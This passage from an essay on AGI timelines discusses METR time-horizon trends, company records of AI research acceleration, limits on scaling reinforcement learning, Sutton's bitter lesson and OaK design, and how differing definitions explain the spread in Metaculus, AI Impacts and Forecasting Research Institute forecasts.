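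METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them as continued exponential progress in some abilities and weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

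Company records of real research show fast progress from a lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

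Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records contradict the popular extrapolations. He finds that agents at OpenAI can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes with an 80% success rate, after he allows for faulty tasks and tools, and that agents at Google can handle tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmark scores predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, at the same success rate. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so exponential progress could close it within a few years. But Naam also reports that the task length OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

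These records are better evidence about AI research than METR's tasks are, but they come from two companies and cover only a few months. Together with METR's results, they make it likely that AI will keep improving at well-defined software tasks. They are much weaker evidence that AI will improve at the same rate on work with unclear goals.

### Data and returns to scale

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly gets around the shortage of human text, because the model's own attempts provide new material. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that this source of progress will also slow. When it appeared, the length of tasks that models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute.

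For example, suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, then raises the share to 50% in a year when total compute quadruples. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. If total compute quadruples again the next year, compute for reinforcement learning can grow at most eightfold, even if the developer spends all of its training compute on it. METR's November results still include exponential gains, so the slowdown hasn't clearly appeared yet, but the period for which it was predicted isn't over.

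Reinforcement learning also needs a reward. A program can check a proof in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research project was worth starting. Current methods therefore have more room to improve in mathematics and programming than in work where nobody can quickly judge the results.

In the records that Thompson and colleagues collected, performance rose with the logarithm of compute. If language models follow the same pattern, and compute grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, progress from compute will be about a third as fast. Someone who expects AGI soon because of recent trends is therefore relying on compute continuing to grow quickly, as well as on the method.

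### How the threshold changes the date

Even a steady trend gives very different dates for different targets. The table below shows how long task lengths would take to reach a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). Rows starting at 16 hours use the limit of METR's reliable measurements, at 50% success. Rows starting at 16 minutes use Naam's estimate for real research at OpenAI, at 80% success.

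| Starting length | Target | If lengths double every 4 months | If lengths double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | a working month | 14 months | 2 years |
| 16 hours | a working year | 2 years 4 months | 4 years 1 month |
| 16 minutes | a working month | 3 years 1 month | 5 years 5 months |
| 16 minutes | a working year | 4 years 3 months | 7 years 6 months |

These are dates for long software and research tasks. A system that completed them might still be unable to do most other things, so the meaning of "general" matters even more than the doubling time:

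- General method: Newell, Shaw and Simon had one in 1957, so there is nothing to wait for.
- General system: language models passed this threshold years ago, at least at a modest level of skill.
- General learner: this depends on how efficient the learning has to be. The forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* requires a machine to learn from as few examples as a person does, and gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance by 2032. Longer training on more data does nothing by itself to meet that requirement.
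- Human breadth: if a system has to match people in every area, the slowest area sets the date. A machine that reached human level in nine areas by 2027 and in long-term memory by 2040 would become AGI in 2040.
- Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's scale has no pass mark, and no computable agent can be sure of reaching the top. "Near" has no meaning here until someone chooses a score.
- Economic breadth: most office work could come within reach long before nursing or building. METR's trends have some bearing on the office work, but they are a poor guide to robots.

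### Why the lesson can also support a longer wait

Someone can accept all of Sutton's essay and still expect AGI to take longer than these trends suggest. In his history, even the programs that lost improved for years before they levelled off. If language models rely too heavily on human knowledge, as Sutton believes, we should expect their scores to rise before levelling off too. Rising scores are therefore compatible both with language models reaching AGI and with a different method overtaking them first.

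Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he expected to see language models overtaken, but he was more cautious in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. He said "we just have to see" whether something will eventually supersede them, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

As an alternative, Sutton proposes an agent design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent sets itself small problems, much as a baby tries to make a toy repeat a sound. For each problem, it learns a way of behaving that solves it, which Sutton calls an option, and then learns what tends to happen when it uses that option. It can then plan in these larger steps instead of individual muscle movements. Sutton imagines that the core of the design might fit into about five pages of code. But OaK requires reliable continual learning. He said researchers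 had needed this for 40 years but "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he couldn't show any large-scale examples.

Javed expects the change of method to make results worse before they get better. He told Sequoia Capital that the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. If he is right and language models level off before reaching AGI, the wait will include the time a new method needs to catch up. The bitter lesson gives no way to estimate that time.

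Sutton is optimistic. In the same interview he said that his programme was "within reach", because computers are now so fast and researchers have at least "inklings" of how to carry out each step. He did not give a year. Javed estimated that in "five to ten years" a model with a trillion weights might run on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton supported this by calculating that doubling hardware efficiency every 18 months gives roughly a hundredfold improvement in ten years. The estimate is about energy use and doesn't show when AGI will arrive, since an efficient model could still be narrow and an AGI could need far more than 20 watts.

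Sutton also doubts that the lesson has to hold in future. Patel had asked him to imagine millions of AI researchers, whose number would grow with compute. Methods that relied on human expertise lost out in the past partly because the supply of experts grew more slowly than the supply of chips. If AI systems could provide expertise in proportion to compute, building it into programs might scale. Sutton first objected that AlphaZero had improved by learning from experience, without anyone else's expertise. He then called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that what held for 70 years need not hold for the next 70. METR's findings at Anthropic may be an early, partial example of what Patel described, so even the claim that scalable general methods win is less secure for the coming decades than for the past ones.

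### Forecasts with different definitions

Forecasters combine all these uncertainties into a date, but they don't all forecast the same event. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI.

To count as weakly general AI, a single system has to pass a fairly easy version of Turing's test, score at least 90% on a hard set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university entrance exam), and explore the whole first level of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. MuZero scored 0 in that game. The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answers or describe its progress.

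To count as general AI, the system has to pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it through text, images and sound. It must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car, average at least 90% on questions from a wide range of academic subjects with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 of them. The survey asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) set the threshold at AI outperforming a professional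 at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predictions.

| Forecast | Must the AI do physical work? | Median date | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | no | August 2028 | as of July 2026 |
| Metaculus, first "general" AI | yes, assemble a model car | October 2032 | as of July 2026 |
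| AI Impacts, every task | yes | 2047 | autumn 2023 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | yes | 2116 | autumn 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | no | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | no | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The definitions probably explain most of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates, because the same website collected both on the same day from groups of similar size. Neither question requires a system to hold down a job, so a system could meet the criteria for both and still fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

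The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey has a different cause, most likely the wording of the questions. Researchers asked when every occupation could be automated first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have brought practical difficulties to mind. Differences between the respondents can't explain the gap, because the survey assigned researchers to the two questions at random. The definitions can't explain it either. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. The answers about occupations are also unstable. Their median moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, compared with 13 years for tasks.

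The Forecasting Research Institute's dates must be corrected before they can be compared with the others, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. The institute's definition is stricter than Metaculus's about professional skill but doesn't require a robot, and its panel is made up of selected experts, while Metaculus uses volunteers. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap of 18 years or more comes from the different definitions and how much from the different forecasters. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

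Individual predictions vary just as much. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, thought AGI was about ten years away, according to Fortune (2025), while Altman predicted that AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, several people who study AI risk moved their forecasts much earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively" implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better evidence. Even people who worry about such risks usually still think the most extreme ones are a few years away.

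The forecasts that followed METR's report are newer than any in the table, so some of the difference reflects what people knew when they answered. They also concern different events. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An automated AI researcher could arrive first and still be narrow by most of the definitions above, because it might be unable to run a law firm or repair a roof. People who expect it to lead quickly to AGI are also predicting that it would soon discover how to build a more general system.
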